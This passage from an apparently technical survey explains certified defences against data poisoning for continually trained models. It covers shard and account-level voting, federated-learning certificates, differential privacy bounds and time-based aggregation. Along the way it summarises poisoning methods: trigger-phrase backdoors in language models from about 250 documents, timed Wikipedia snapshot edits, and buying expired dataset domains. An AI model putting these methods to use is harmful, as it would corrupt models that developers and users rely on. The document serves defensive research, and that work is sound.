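One important advantage of interval bounds for a model that keeps learning is that the developer never has to go back to old data, because the intervals already contain every weight value that past poison could have produced. To continue training, the developer needs only the current weights and the two ends of each interval, and each new step takes the same amount of computation as before. The kernel certificate, by contrast, describes a model trained to completion on one dataset, so adding data means solving the whole problem again.

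The attacker also gets a new budget of $n$ replacements with every batch, whereas a vote over a fixed number of shards has one budget for the model's whole history. The guarantee holds even if the attacker watches the weights and adapts, since each step already allows for the worst replacements at any point in the box. But the clean samples must be the same as they would have been without the attack, so any samples that honest users change in response to a poisoned model's answers would count towards the budget too.

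The intervals widen with every step unless something contracts them. In the simplified example, with 100 steps per update, the half-width can reach 2 after the first update and 20 after the tenth. By then the certificate may no longer cover any predictions, even if every recent sample was clean and the model has recovered.

Weight decay can stop the intervals from growing if it is strong enough to outweigh both the new poison and the looseness of interval arithmetic. Regularisation has a similar role in defences against adaptive attackers. The developer has to apply the decay by multiplying both ends of each interval by the decay factor. If the decay is part of the gradient instead, interval arithmetic turns the contraction into more growth, as it did with the pull towards $\bar z$. Strong decay also erases useful learning. Shrinking the weights towards those of a trusted model, instead of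 towards zero, would contract the intervals just as fast and erase less of what that model had learned.

The developer could also go back to a trusted model at each update and retrain it on recent data only, as in the experiment with retinal scans. This resets every interval to zero width, and the number of training steps since the trusted model then limits how wide the intervals can grow. However, the updated model loses whatever earlier versions had learned from older user data.

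## Counting malicious users instead of samples

One account can rate hundreds of answers, so a budget counted in samples is a poor measure of how many people it takes to poison a model. Suppose a developer trains 50 models on disjoint shards, as Levine and Feizi do, and one malicious user submits 300 ratings. If a hash assigns each rating to a shard separately, the ratings have an 89% chance of reaching all 50 shards even if the user doesn't try to spread them, and in the worst case the user then controls every model's vote.

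The developer can fix this by hashing the account instead of the sample. All 300 ratings then go to the same shard and affect one model. The proof based on the vote margin is the same, except that the radius is now measured in accounts. In the earlier example, where "cat" beat "dog" by 31 votes to 12, the radius of nine now covers nine malicious users, however much each contributes. An honest account that an attacker takes over counts as one malicious user, because it stays in its shard.

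An account's shard must depend on that account alone. A developer can safely put accounts that seem to belong to the same person into one shard if the link is a fixed fact, such as a shared payment card, but not if software infers the link from behaviour. An attacker could then imitate honest users and so move their accounts to other shards. An abuse filter that learns from everyone's data causes the same problem when it bans people, because one attacker's data could affect every shard by changing which honest accounts are banned.

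### Fake accounts and very active users

An attacker can exceed a radius of nine accounts by opening ten. This may cost almost nothing if registration takes only an email address, or $200 if each account needs a $20 monthly subscription. Developers can raise the cost by hashing something harder to obtain, such as a verified phone number. A company that sells to businesses could hash by customer, so that an attacker who controls 500 logins at one firm still has only one vote.

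Assigning data to shards by user instead of by sample makes the shards more uneven. Hashing 1,000 accounts into 50 shards gives an average of 20 per shard, but the smallest shard will probably have about ten and the largest about 30. Very active users make this worse. If 20 people in a shard contribute 100 ratings each and another contributes 10,000, that one person supplies 83% of the shard's data. The certificate still holds, but the shard's model mostly learns that person's opinions.

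Capping ratings per user helps. With a cap of 200, the same person supplies 9% of the data. The cap has to be a fixed number, or at least one that attackers can't influence. If the developer set it to the average number of ratings per user, one attacker could change the cap for every shard.

User-level guarantees also make it harder to learn things that few people know. If a prediction has a radius of 20 accounts, removing any 20 users would not change it, so it can't be something that only those 20 taught the model. If only 20 specialists correct the model about a rare disease, a prediction certified against 20 malicious users can't reflect their corrections. Hashing by sample would have spread those corrections over all 50 models.

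### Voting over groups of clients

Much of the research on user-level certificates is about federated learning, in which many phones or organisations, called clients, train a model together without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back the change in the weights. The server combines the changes, often by averaging them, and repeats the process. Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Android keyboard.

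A malicious client can send the server any numbers it likes, so it isn't limited to supplying bad data. If the server takes a plain average, one client can set the shared weights to whatever the attacker wants by sending large enough numbers. Some servers use more robust rules, such as taking the median of the clients' values for each weight. These rules can limit how far the weights move, but they don't guarantee that any prediction stays the same, and researchers have found attacks that still do serious damage.

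Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, instead train many shared models, each with a random group of $k$ of the $n$ clients, and let the models vote. The certificate works like the one for bagging, except that it counts clients. With $m$ malicious clients, a prediction is safe if the vote shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ satisfy

$$p_1-p_2>2\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom nk}\right),$$

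where the fraction on the right is the share of possible groups that contain no malicious client. With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 malicious clients, 18.4% of the groups contain a malicious client, so the winner needs a lead of more than 36.7 points. Because the proof gives up on any group with a malicious client in it, it covers tampering with the training procedure as well as the data. Certificates that count samples don't cover this.

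Cao, Jia and Gong divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST digits among 1,000 simulated clients and trained 500 models. They certified that 88% of test images would be classified correctly even if 20 clients, holding about 1,200 of the training images, were malicious. With only one shared model and plain averaging by the server, a single malicious client reduces certified accuracy to zero.

Certified accuracy reached zero at 61 malicious clients, partly because the method has to estimate the vote from a sample of 500 models. Even if all 500 agree, this proves a lead of only about 93.7 percentage points, and a guarantee against 61 malicious clients requires slightly more. If the developer could train a model for every possible group of clients, a unanimous vote would be guaranteed to hold against up to 66 malicious clients.

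When there are few clients, a model can be trained on every possible group of them. Another experiment used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Thirty people form only 435 pairs, so Cao, Jia and Gong trained a model on each pair and needed no estimate. Some predictions remained certified with eight malicious people. With nine, more than half of the pairs would include a malicious person, so no prediction could be certified.

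Real users' data differ much more than random samples from one dataset. In the most uneven version of the MNIST experiment, where most of a client's images showed the same digit, certified accuracy with ten malicious clients was still 83%. Each model was less accurate, but voting recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### Fixed groups instead of random ones

A year later, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that hashes user IDs into fixed groups, which is the account-based sharding described above. Its guarantee is deterministic, and each client trains only one model. With 500 groups, it certified 81% of MNIST test images against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, and 74% when clients held uneven mixtures of digits.

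One hundred clients hold about 6,000 images, or 10% of the training data. Levine and Feizi's vote over 3,000 shards could never certify a prediction against more than 1,500 inserted images. The user-level certificate covers more images because the poison is confined to 100 clients. It would give no protection against an attacker who spread 6,000 images across all the clients.

The results are also surprising given how small the groups were. Hashing 1,000 clients into 500 groups leaves about 68 groups empty on average and about 135 with a single client. A real developer would probably use fewer groups and accept a lower ceiling, or wait until there were more users. A test on posts by 80,000 Reddit users also used 500 groups, with about 160 users in each, so the ceiling was still 250 malicious users. That was 25% of the clients in the MNIST experiment but only 0.3% of the Reddit users.

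Random groups did better than fixed ones against large numbers of malicious clients and worse against small numbers. With groups of two, a unanimous vote of 500 models withstands about 270 malicious clients out of 1,000 if the groups are random, compared with 250 if they are fixed. But random groups could not certify any predictions on CIFAR-10, where the experiment had only 20 models. Even if all 20 agree, the estimate guarantees only a true vote share of at least 45%, so the method has to abstain.

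Fixed groups don't have to increase the clients' workload. In ordinary federated learning, each client might take part in 100 of 1,000 rounds. Under FLCert, it can take part in all 100 rounds of training its own group's model, which is the same amount of work. After 100 rounds, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 73%, close to its peak. The extra work comes after training, in storing and running 500 models.

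### One shared model with noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this extra computation by training a single shared model. After each round, the server shrinks the weight vector if its length exceeds a limit $\rho$, then adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final weights and combines their predictions by vote. The copies take little compute because they aren't trained separately.

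The certificate covers a much narrower attack. The malicious clients plant a backdoor by altering some of their training samples, and the proof assumes a limit on the size of each alteration. They all attack in the same round and behave honestly afterwards. The proof also requires a convex loss, so the experiments used a single-layer classifier on digits, letters and loan applications. Cao, Zhang and colleagues gave CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against one malicious client, because a real attacker can ignore the limit on alterations. That score is correct for attacks without such a limit, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee Xie and colleagues claim.

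The part of the proof most relevant to a model that keeps learning shows that the effect of old poison fades. The proof uses an $f$-divergence to measure the distance between the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned models. Each clean round multiplies the bound on this distance by the probability that a normally distributed number lies within $\rho/\sigma$ standard deviations of its mean. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, the factor is about 0.954, so 100 clean rounds reduce the bound by more than 99%.

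Those settings would ruin the model. A single-layer classifier for MNIST has about 7,850 weights, so adding noise of size $\sigma$ to each gives a noise vector of length about $89\sigma$, which is 44 times the maximum length allowed for the weight vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues tested CRFL with $\rho=15$ and $\sigma=0.01$. This makes $\rho/\sigma$ equal to 1,500, and the factor is then so close to one that the bound never noticeably shrinks. Xie and colleagues also found that more rounds did not increase the largest radius they could certify, which they attributed to numerical problems.

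They suggest repeating the analysis for attacks that occur at a fixed frequency. In that case, the starting point for each attack has to include the distance left over from earlier ones.

### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits what any user can do to the probabilities of different outcomes. A randomised learner $\mathcal M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private at the level of users if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data, and any set $S$ of possible models,

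$$\Pr(\mathcal M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\mathcal M(D')\in S).$$

User-level differential privacy limits how much one user's data can affect the trained model, whether that data is one rating or ten thousand. Developers can achieve this by limiting how far each user can move the weights and adding enough noise to hide a movement of that size. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one user can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105.

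The definition exists to protect users' secrets, but it applies equally to users who lie. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities, over the noise in training, that the trained model gives its most likely answer and the runner-up to some question. Now change the data of $r$ users, one user at a time. Each change alters any probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so $r$ changes alter it by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$. This is called group privacy. At worst, the winner's probability falls to $e^{-r\varepsilon}p_1$ and the runner-up's rises to $e^{r\varepsilon}p_2$. The winner therefore stays ahead if

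$$p_1>e^{2r\varepsilon}\,p_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.05, the prediction withstands two malicious users at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 14 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. A slightly better calculation applies the definition to the event that the model gives any answer other than the winner. That event has a probability of 0.1, which $r$ malicious users can multiply by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$, so the two figures rise to three and 18.

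The certificate applies to the most likely answer across many hypothetical training runs. A developer who trains once gets only one of these models, which in the example has a 10% chance of giving a different answer even without an attack. To output the most likely answer reliably, the developer would have to train many models, each with fresh noise, and take their most common answer. For a single model, a more useful measure is how much an attacker can raise the probability of a particular wrong answer. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten malicious users can raise it from 5% to at most 13.6%.

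Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived a bound of this second kind in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). The attacker tries to minimize a score that measures how far the model is from what he wants, such as the squared distance between its weights and some target weights. If he alters $k$ training items, the expected score can't fall below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, he needs to alter at least seven items to halve the score. With 100 items, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because it allows the score to fall by a factor of about 22,000.

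Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the bound allows. In one test, the attacker tried to push a private classifier towards target weights by moving points in a dataset of 317. The attacker's loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3.43 when he could move ten points and 1.20 when he could move all of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or their attacks were too weak, though the losses came closer to the bound as $\varepsilon$ grew.

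Guarantees that count single training items are seriously weak against a user who submits many ratings. A user with 300 ratings counts as a group of 300 items, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ per item, that user could change probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. To protect against such a user, the noise has to hide everything they contribute, which usually requires more noise or less influence for active users.

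In practice, private training often adds Gaussian noise and allows a small additional error $\delta$ on the right-hand side of the definition. Group privacy magnifies this error too. For $r$ users it becomes

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{r\varepsilon}-1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

With $\delta=10^{-5}$, 14 users and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total is about 0.0003, which hardly matters. With ten users and $\varepsilon=1$, it is 0.13.

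Later work has tried to get stronger guarantees from the same noise. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the result of Ma and colleagues into certificates for individual predictions by improving the analysis of group privacy. They studied training that adds Gaussian noise and uses a random part of the data at each step. Malicious samples rarely all appear in the same batch, so assuming that they do overstates their effect. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) studies a similar link between privacy and robustness for clients in federated learning.

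*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses a learner's full privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. Using a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair instead would discard much of what the developer knows about the noise. The profile also makes it practical to analyse a training run with many noisy steps.

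### What happens after ten updates

Each time a learner reuses a person's data, that person gets another chance to influence the weights. The simplest composition rule is to add up the updates' values of $\varepsilon$. After ten updates at 0.1 each with the same users, the total is 1, and the example prediction withstands only one malicious user, down from 14. By the nineteenth update, even the better calculation can't rule out that a single user has changed the most likely answer. More careful accounting can slow this decline, especially with Gaussian noise and a small $\delta$.

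The total doesn't grow in this way if each person contributes to only one update. Later updates start from weights that the person has already influenced, but processing those weights further can't increase that person's effect on the probabilities. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the example then withstands 14 malicious users in total, however many updates there are. This only works if people can't come back under new names.

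Poison can also change what honest users say, a problem that differential privacy solves but most other certificates leave open. Given any particular sequence of models that the developer might release, honest users would give the same ratings with or without an attack. At each update, the datasets with and without the attack therefore differ only in the malicious users' data, and the attack changes the probability of the next model by a factor of at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$. Multiplying these factors over all the updates gives the same total as before. The argument holds even if the attackers watch the models and adapt, provided that they influence honest users only through the models.

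A vote over shards doesn't provide such protection by itself. It would provide it if every answer that honest users rated had a certified radius at least as large as the attack, because those users would then have seen the same answers without the attack. But even on MNIST, many answers don't have a certified radius that large.

Differential privacy is difficult to use here because it requires so much noise. The certificate in the example doesn't cover even one malicious user if the total $\varepsilon$ is above 1.9. Having more users helps, because hiding one person's contribution takes much less noise in an average over a million people than in an average over a thousand. If a developer has few users, adding enough noise for a useful certificate may leave the model too poor to be useful.

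### Private, shared and merged weights

A developer can avoid much of this by giving each user separate weights. For example, all users might share a large frozen model, and each might also have a small set of extra weights trained only on their own conversations. Malicious users can then damage only their own assistants, so the certified radius for everyone else is unlimited, without voting or noise.

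This isolates users from each other but not from what they read. If an honest user asks the assistant to summarise a web page that an attacker wrote, and the assistant later trains on the conversation, the poison enters through an honest account. Someone who steals an account can also train that user's weights. As with shards, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the frozen model or in training settings tuned on everyone's data.

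The main disadvantage is that users don't benefit from each other's corrections. If a thousand people each teach their assistant that a law has changed, the next person's assistant still gets it wrong. Storage may also be a problem. Ten million extra weights per user take up about 20 megabytes at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes for a million users.

When users share a model's weights, one user's correction or poisoned rating can affect everyone. Users are isolated from each other only if the developer adds isolation, for example by training separate models for groups of accounts or by limiting each user's influence and masking it with noise.

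Some systems could train private weights for each user and periodically merge them into a common model. Users are isolated from one another only between merges. Merging by plain averaging is the same operation as a round of federated learning, so one malicious user can send weights large enough to take over the merged model.

Limiting the length of each user's change before averaging prevents this. If 1,000 users merge their weights and each change has a length of at most 1, ten malicious users can move the average by at most 0.02. But the honest users then continue from slightly different weights, so their next changes will also differ. The 0.02 bound therefore holds only for the first merge, and even there it doesn't guarantee that predictions stay the same.

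Adding noise at the merge gives a guarantee that lasts longer. If each merge is differentially private at the level of users, the malicious users' effect on the common model is bounded, even after an honest user trains the merged weights further on private data. That user's own data needs no noise in the private copy. Only the merges count toward composition, not the private training between them. In the example, one merge at $\varepsilon=0.1$ after ten private updates tolerates 14 malicious users, while merging after every update tolerates only one. However, merging less often means that users must wait ten updates to learn from each other.

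The developer could also merge users' weights only within fixed groups of accounts and let the groups' models vote. Each user's private weights must then start from their own group's model, because if the server sent everyone an average over all the groups, poison from one account would reach every group's model at the next merge. A user who wanted a personal version of the whole vote would need a private copy of each group's model.

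## Monthly updates and budgets measured in time

Suppose a vote over shards withstands 200 poisoned samples. An attacker who adds ten a week reaches that limit in 20 weeks, even if the developer collects a million honest samples in the meantime, because with a fixed number of shards, the limit applies to the model's whole history. Counting accounts instead of samples only slows the attacker down, because he can keep opening fake ones.

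Clean text may not dilute the poison either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack took about 250 poisoned documents at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. An attacker who added ten documents a week would reach 250 in 25 weeks. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

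The developer could drop old data by retraining every week on only the last 19 weeks. The training set would then never contain more than 190 of the attacker's samples, which is within the certified radius. But this only works if he hasn't underestimated the attacker's rate, and a script that can post ten samples can usually post ten thousand. At 20 samples a week, the attacker would exceed the radius in the eleventh week.

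### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit when an attacker can poison the data rather than how many samples he can poison. The earliness of an attack is how long before the present it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. If the first poisoned sample arrived in March, the last in April, and the newest data is from July, the attack has a duration of two months and an earliness of five, counting in whole calendar months. Within the limits on earliness and duration, the attacker can add any number of samples from any number of accounts.

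This works only if every sample has a timestamp. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can choose when to submit data but can't forge its timestamp.

Some real attacks are very short. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one against Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the English edition, which Wikipedia takes on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out roughly when the process will reach a given article and edit it just before. Moderators usually revert vandalism on the live page within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version. An attacker could do this to many articles at once, so the attack might exceed a budget measured in samples, but all of the poison would carry the same date.

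However, duration includes the time when the attacker is inactive. If he repeats the trick before every snapshot for a year, the attack's duration is a year, even though he was active for only a few hours in total.

### One new model each month

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, is a vote over models trained on data from different periods. At the end of each month, for example, the developer trains a new base model on the last $n$ months of data, and the latest $k$ models vote. With $n=1$, this is the same as voting over disjoint shards, except that the data is split by month instead of by hash.

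To certify against attacks that began within the last $\tau$ months, the developer ignores the newest $\tau$ models, since the attacker may control all of them. The other $k-\tau$ models were finished before the attack began. Let $m_c$ be the number of these older models that vote for the winning class $c$, and $m_{c'}$ the number that vote for a rival $c'$. The worst the attacker can do is to give all $\tau$ newest votes to the rival, so the prediction is safe if, for every rival,

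$$m_c\;\ge\;m_{c'}+\tau+\mathbb 1[c'<c],$$

where the last term again covers ties.

If the first nine of 12 monthly models split 7 to 2, the rival can reach at most $2+3=5$ votes by winning all of the last three. Seven votes still win, even if the tie-break rule requires a lead of one, so the prediction survives any attack begun within the last three months, however those three models actually vote. If all three already back the rival, the full count is 7 to 5, and the ordinary shard formula would allow for at most one poisoned month. The temporal certificate still allows for three, because the attacker gains no votes by taking over models that already back the rival.

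Duration is harder because the attack may have happened at any time. A poisoned month is in the training data of $n$ models, so an attack that lasts $\tau$ months reaches at most

$$w=n+\tau-1$$

models, all in a row. With $n=3$, for example, poison from May to July reaches the five models trained at the end of May, June, July, August and September. The developer doesn't know which run of $w$ models the attacker has reached, so he tries every one. Each time, he removes the run and checks that the winner would still be ahead if all $w$ votes went to the rival. If the winner passes this test for every run and every rival, no attack of that duration can change the prediction.

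Suppose the 12 models vote 10 to 2 and the two in the minority are the oldest. With $n=1$, a three-month attack can flip three of the majority's votes, making the count 7 to 5. With $n=3$, the same attack reaches five models and can make the count 5 to 7.

A larger $n$ gives each base model more data and should make it more accurate. It doesn't weaken the earliness guarantee, because that proof already counts every model trained since the attack began as compromised, but it does weaken the duration guarantee. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand an attack that began more than $k/2$ months ago or, if the attack may have come at any time, one that lasted more than $k/2-n+1$ months. With $k=24$, the second limit is 12 months for $n=1$ and seven for $n=6$. A larger $k$ raises both limits but keeps older models in the vote.

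After $n+k-1$ months, a poisoned sample no longer affects any model that votes, so it stops counting against the budget and a new attack has to start from zero. The developer trains only one model each month but still has to store and run all $k$.

### A test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi's benchmark simulates a developer who collects data continuously and regularly deploys an updated model. The task is to sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines into news categories. The headlines span 71 months, or about 2,700 a month. The classifiers take their inputs from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model whose weights stay frozen. The baseline accuracy is 54.09%.

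With $n=1$ and $k=24$, temporal aggregation provably protected a sizable share of the inputs against attacks begun up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasting up to 6–9 months. These results are close to the best that 24 models can do, since even a unanimous vote guarantees at most 12 months in either case. The duration figures should be lower, because a guarantee against attacks lasting up to eight months covers every attack begun within the last eight months, as well as attacks of that length begun earlier.

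These attacks are large by the standards of other certificates. Eight months of data is about 21,600 headlines, and the attacker could have replaced all of them and added millions more. But headlines suit the method because old models stay useful for a long time. An article about a football match belongs under sport whether it appeared last week or two years ago. The frozen RoBERTa features also help, because a month of headlines is far too little to learn English from. As with other shared feature extractors, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in RoBERTa's own training data.

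### Protection against new poison delays new facts

A prediction certified against 20 users can't reflect what only those 20 know. Similarly, a prediction certified against attacks that began within the last three months can't depend on anything the models learned in that time, true or false.

Suppose a country elects a new president, and every model trained before the election gives the old president's name. With $k=24$, it takes 13 months before models that give the new name are sure to have a majority, and at least 15 to certify the new name against attacks begun within three months. In the meantime the ensemble gives the old name, at first with a strong certificate. One month after the election, 23 of the 24 models still give the old name, and no attack begun in the last 11 months could change the ensemble's answer.

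The developer can shorten the delay by training a new model every week instead of every month. With 24 weekly models, the new name wins after 13 weeks, but the certificate can't cover attacks that began more than 12 weeks ago. The longest possible protection is half the number of models times the length of a period, and the result of the vote takes roughly that long to change. Giving the newer models extra votes doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because an attacker who controls those models gets the extra votes too.

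A single model that trains on new data has no such delay. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on web pages crawled after their original data ended. They then tested the models on questions taken from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.09. Average scores on thirteen general tests barely changed.

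These gains are modest, and they are net of many answers that got worse. In the model that gained most, 25% of the true-or-false questions about later news went from wrong to right, but 13% went from right to wrong. Still, a single update was enough to teach some new facts, and it could presumably also teach a false claim that appeared on enough web pages.

### Who sets the date

The assumption about timestamps is safe only if the collector, not the creator, sets them. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the two dates for nearly 2.9 million Windows programs, about half of them malicious. The creator's date is the compilation time stored in the file, which anyone can change. The collector's date is the day the file first reached a scanning service. In the test data, the two dates were within 30 days of each other for only 22% of files. For the median malicious file, the creator's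 date was more than eight years before the collector's.

Some of this is deliberate. Raff and Kapoor list many hacking groups that falsify dates to blend in or confuse investigators. But a third of the harmless test files also had dates that were obviously wrong by their rule, sometimes because the build software puts a fixed value in that field. They also tried to repair the dates with machine learning, but none of their models could put the files into a useful order of first appearance.

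The certificate requires only that poisoned data carry a date no earlier than the start of the attack. An arrival date recorded by the collector always meets this condition, so the date a file was made isn't needed. A clean file that arrives years late counts as new. For ratings from a developer's own users, the server's clock is enough.

Web data is more difficult. Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, from which users must download the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and serve new images from the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images for $60. If the developer dates each image by when its address was added to the list, the new poison looks years old, and the earliness guarantee fails.

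One remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A match shows that the image is the same as when the list was made. But websites often resize and re-encode images. In one dataset of about 400 million images, Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million had changed within about five months of release, with no sign of an attack in the domains they checked. A strict check would have rejected all of those. The developer could instead date each image by when he downloaded it, which is safe but puts years of data into one period.

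Web crawls have a related problem. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used were new, and the rest were return visits to pages that may have changed. The date of an address's first visit therefore can't be used to date its text. The date of the latest visit is never earlier than the text itself, but if that date is used, a poisoned page that stays online enters the data again with every crawl, so the attack continues without further action by the attacker.

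Keeping only the first copy of each text would stop this, but the makers of the dataset that Öncel and colleagues used had found that removing duplicates across crawls made their models worse. Keeping only first copies would also let an attacker affect later months by publishing copies of honest pages before the crawler reaches the originals.

### Attackers who are in no hurry

An attacker who spreads poisoned samples over time defeats both budgets. With $n=1$ and $k=24$, one poisoned sample a month for two years reaches every model that votes. With $n=12$, two samples a year apart are enough, because this proof also assumes that one sample can take over a model. A certificate that counts poisoned samples has the opposite strengths. A radius of 200 covers 24 samples over two years, but not 10,000 in one afternoon.

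The developer can get both kinds of protection from one set of models by splitting each month's data into shards with a hash. With 24 months and 50 shards per month, there are 1,200 models, and each sample affects only one. A unanimous vote would then withstand 600 samples inserted at any time, or any number inserted within 12 months. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of a month's data, which is 54 headlines in the HuffPost benchmark.

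Slow poisoning is just as hard to stop in a single model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a model that learns from one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous weights. If an attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of the batches indefinitely, say one in twenty, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the right answer, even if each shift is limited in size. This is because a steady shift caused by an attacker looks the same as a real change in the world, so a model that resists one will also resist the other.

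### Are monthly models a model that keeps learning?

In one sense, the system doesn't keep learning. It is nominally always up to date, but no base model builds on what an earlier one learned. If a fact appears in only one month's data, then with $n=1$ only one of the 24 models was trained on it, and the others will usually outvote that model. A model that keeps its weights can accumulate such facts over years.

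The separation also keeps an old attack contained. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), the attacker could corrupt the images in only one of a sequence of tasks, and knew nothing about the model or the other tasks. The single model still got worse at the tasks it had already learned and had trouble learning later ones. With separate models and $n=1$, the same attack would have affected only one vote.

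Common ways of preserving old knowledge weaken this separation. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that trains a language model on 114 web crawls in sequence. Models that trained only on the newest crawl forgot much of the older ones, and mixing old data back in was essential to prevent this. But if every new model also trains on samples from all earlier months, a single poisoned month can affect every later model, so the duration guarantee no longer holds.

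Hu and Duan propose a defence that uses a single model and keeps no old data. After each batch, it compares the last two changes to the weights in a way that cancels out the influence of everything earlier. If the result is suspiciously large, the learner undoes both updates. For linear regression with altered labels, they prove a bound on the expected error that is proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned batches and $T$ the total number. Ten times as many batches therefore reduce the bound tenfold, provided that the number of poisoned batches doesn't grow.

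In a test on small photographs with 10 of 100 batches poisoned, the defence detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But the theorem covers the error of the weights as a whole, so it can't certify individual predictions. It also assumes that the right answer never changes. If the answer does change, the defence might discard the two updates in which the model first learned about the change.

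Earliness guarantees, unlike duration guarantees, carry over to a single model that keeps learning. Suppose the developer updates one model every month, saves a copy each time, and has the last 24 copies vote. If an attack began three months ago, it can't have affected the 21 copies saved before then, so the earliness proof applies unchanged. This is true even if the developer replays old data, tunes the settings on all his data, or trains with random choices he can't repeat.

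The same argument handles two problems that undermine most other certificates. Poison may change the model's answers and so lead honest users to give different ratings, but this happens only after the attack begins, and the proof already counts every model trained since then as corrupted. For the same reason, an attacker gains nothing by watching the model and adapting, as the attackers that Bose and colleagues study do. However, more than 12 months after an attack begins, at least half of the saved copies descend from poisoned weights, and the vote no longer guarantees anything, even if the attacker stopped after a day.

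## An attacker who watches the model learn

A developer who expects some poison at all times needs a limit on the damage it can do to a model that keeps its weights, because he can't rely on an earliness guarantee.

A small amount of poison can badly damage such a model. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. To stop it forgetting earlier digits, they also trained it on generated images of those digits. The attacker added mislabelled images of the first two digits to the last two stages. With 1% poison, accuracy on those two digits fell from 87% to 23%, while accuracy on the others did not fall.

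Mislabelled digits are fairly easy to filter out, so Liu and Ditzler also designed an attack that leaves every label correct. It slightly alters images from the current stage so that they move the weights in nearly the same direction as mislabelled ones would. In a related digit task, one outlier filter caught up to 98% of the mislabelled images but only about 8% of the altered ones. With 1% poison, the altered images reduced accuracy on the first two digits to 71.9% when the attacker could see the weights, and to 72.5% when he used a substitute model he had trained. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence. The attacks did much less damage on small colour photographs, where 1% poison lowered accuracy by less than two points.

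### A limit on the long-run average loss

Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the current weights and all earlier ones. Each new data point comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$, as it might if a small fraction of users were malicious. The attacker can choose any point in an allowed set, such as the points that the developer's outlier filter would accept.

They treat this as a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes one choice after another, where the next state depends only on the current state, the current choice and chance. The state is the model's weights $\theta$, and the choice is the poisoned point $z^{\text{adv}}$. Chance decides whether the learner receives that point or an honest one, and the update rule then gives the new weights $\theta'$. The attacker wants to maximise some loss $\ell(\theta)$, averaged over the long run:

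$$\rho=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta_t)\right].$$

To find his best strategy, the developer would have to work out the best poisoned point for every possible set of weights. The main theorem avoids this. The developer picks any function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to each set of weights, and calculates

$$C=\max_{\theta,\;z^{\text{adv}}}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

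The long-run average loss is then at most $C$, whatever the attacker does.

To see why, think of $\lambda$ as a score for how much future damage the current weights make possible. By the definition of $C$, the loss at any step is at most $C$ plus the expected fall in this score. Over $T$ steps, the rises and falls cancel out except for the first and last scores, so the total loss is at most

$$TC+\lambda(\theta_0)-\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta_T)].$$

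Dividing by $T$ leaves $C$ plus a remainder that goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided the score stays bounded. The argument assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses his points, so it also holds for an attacker who adapts.

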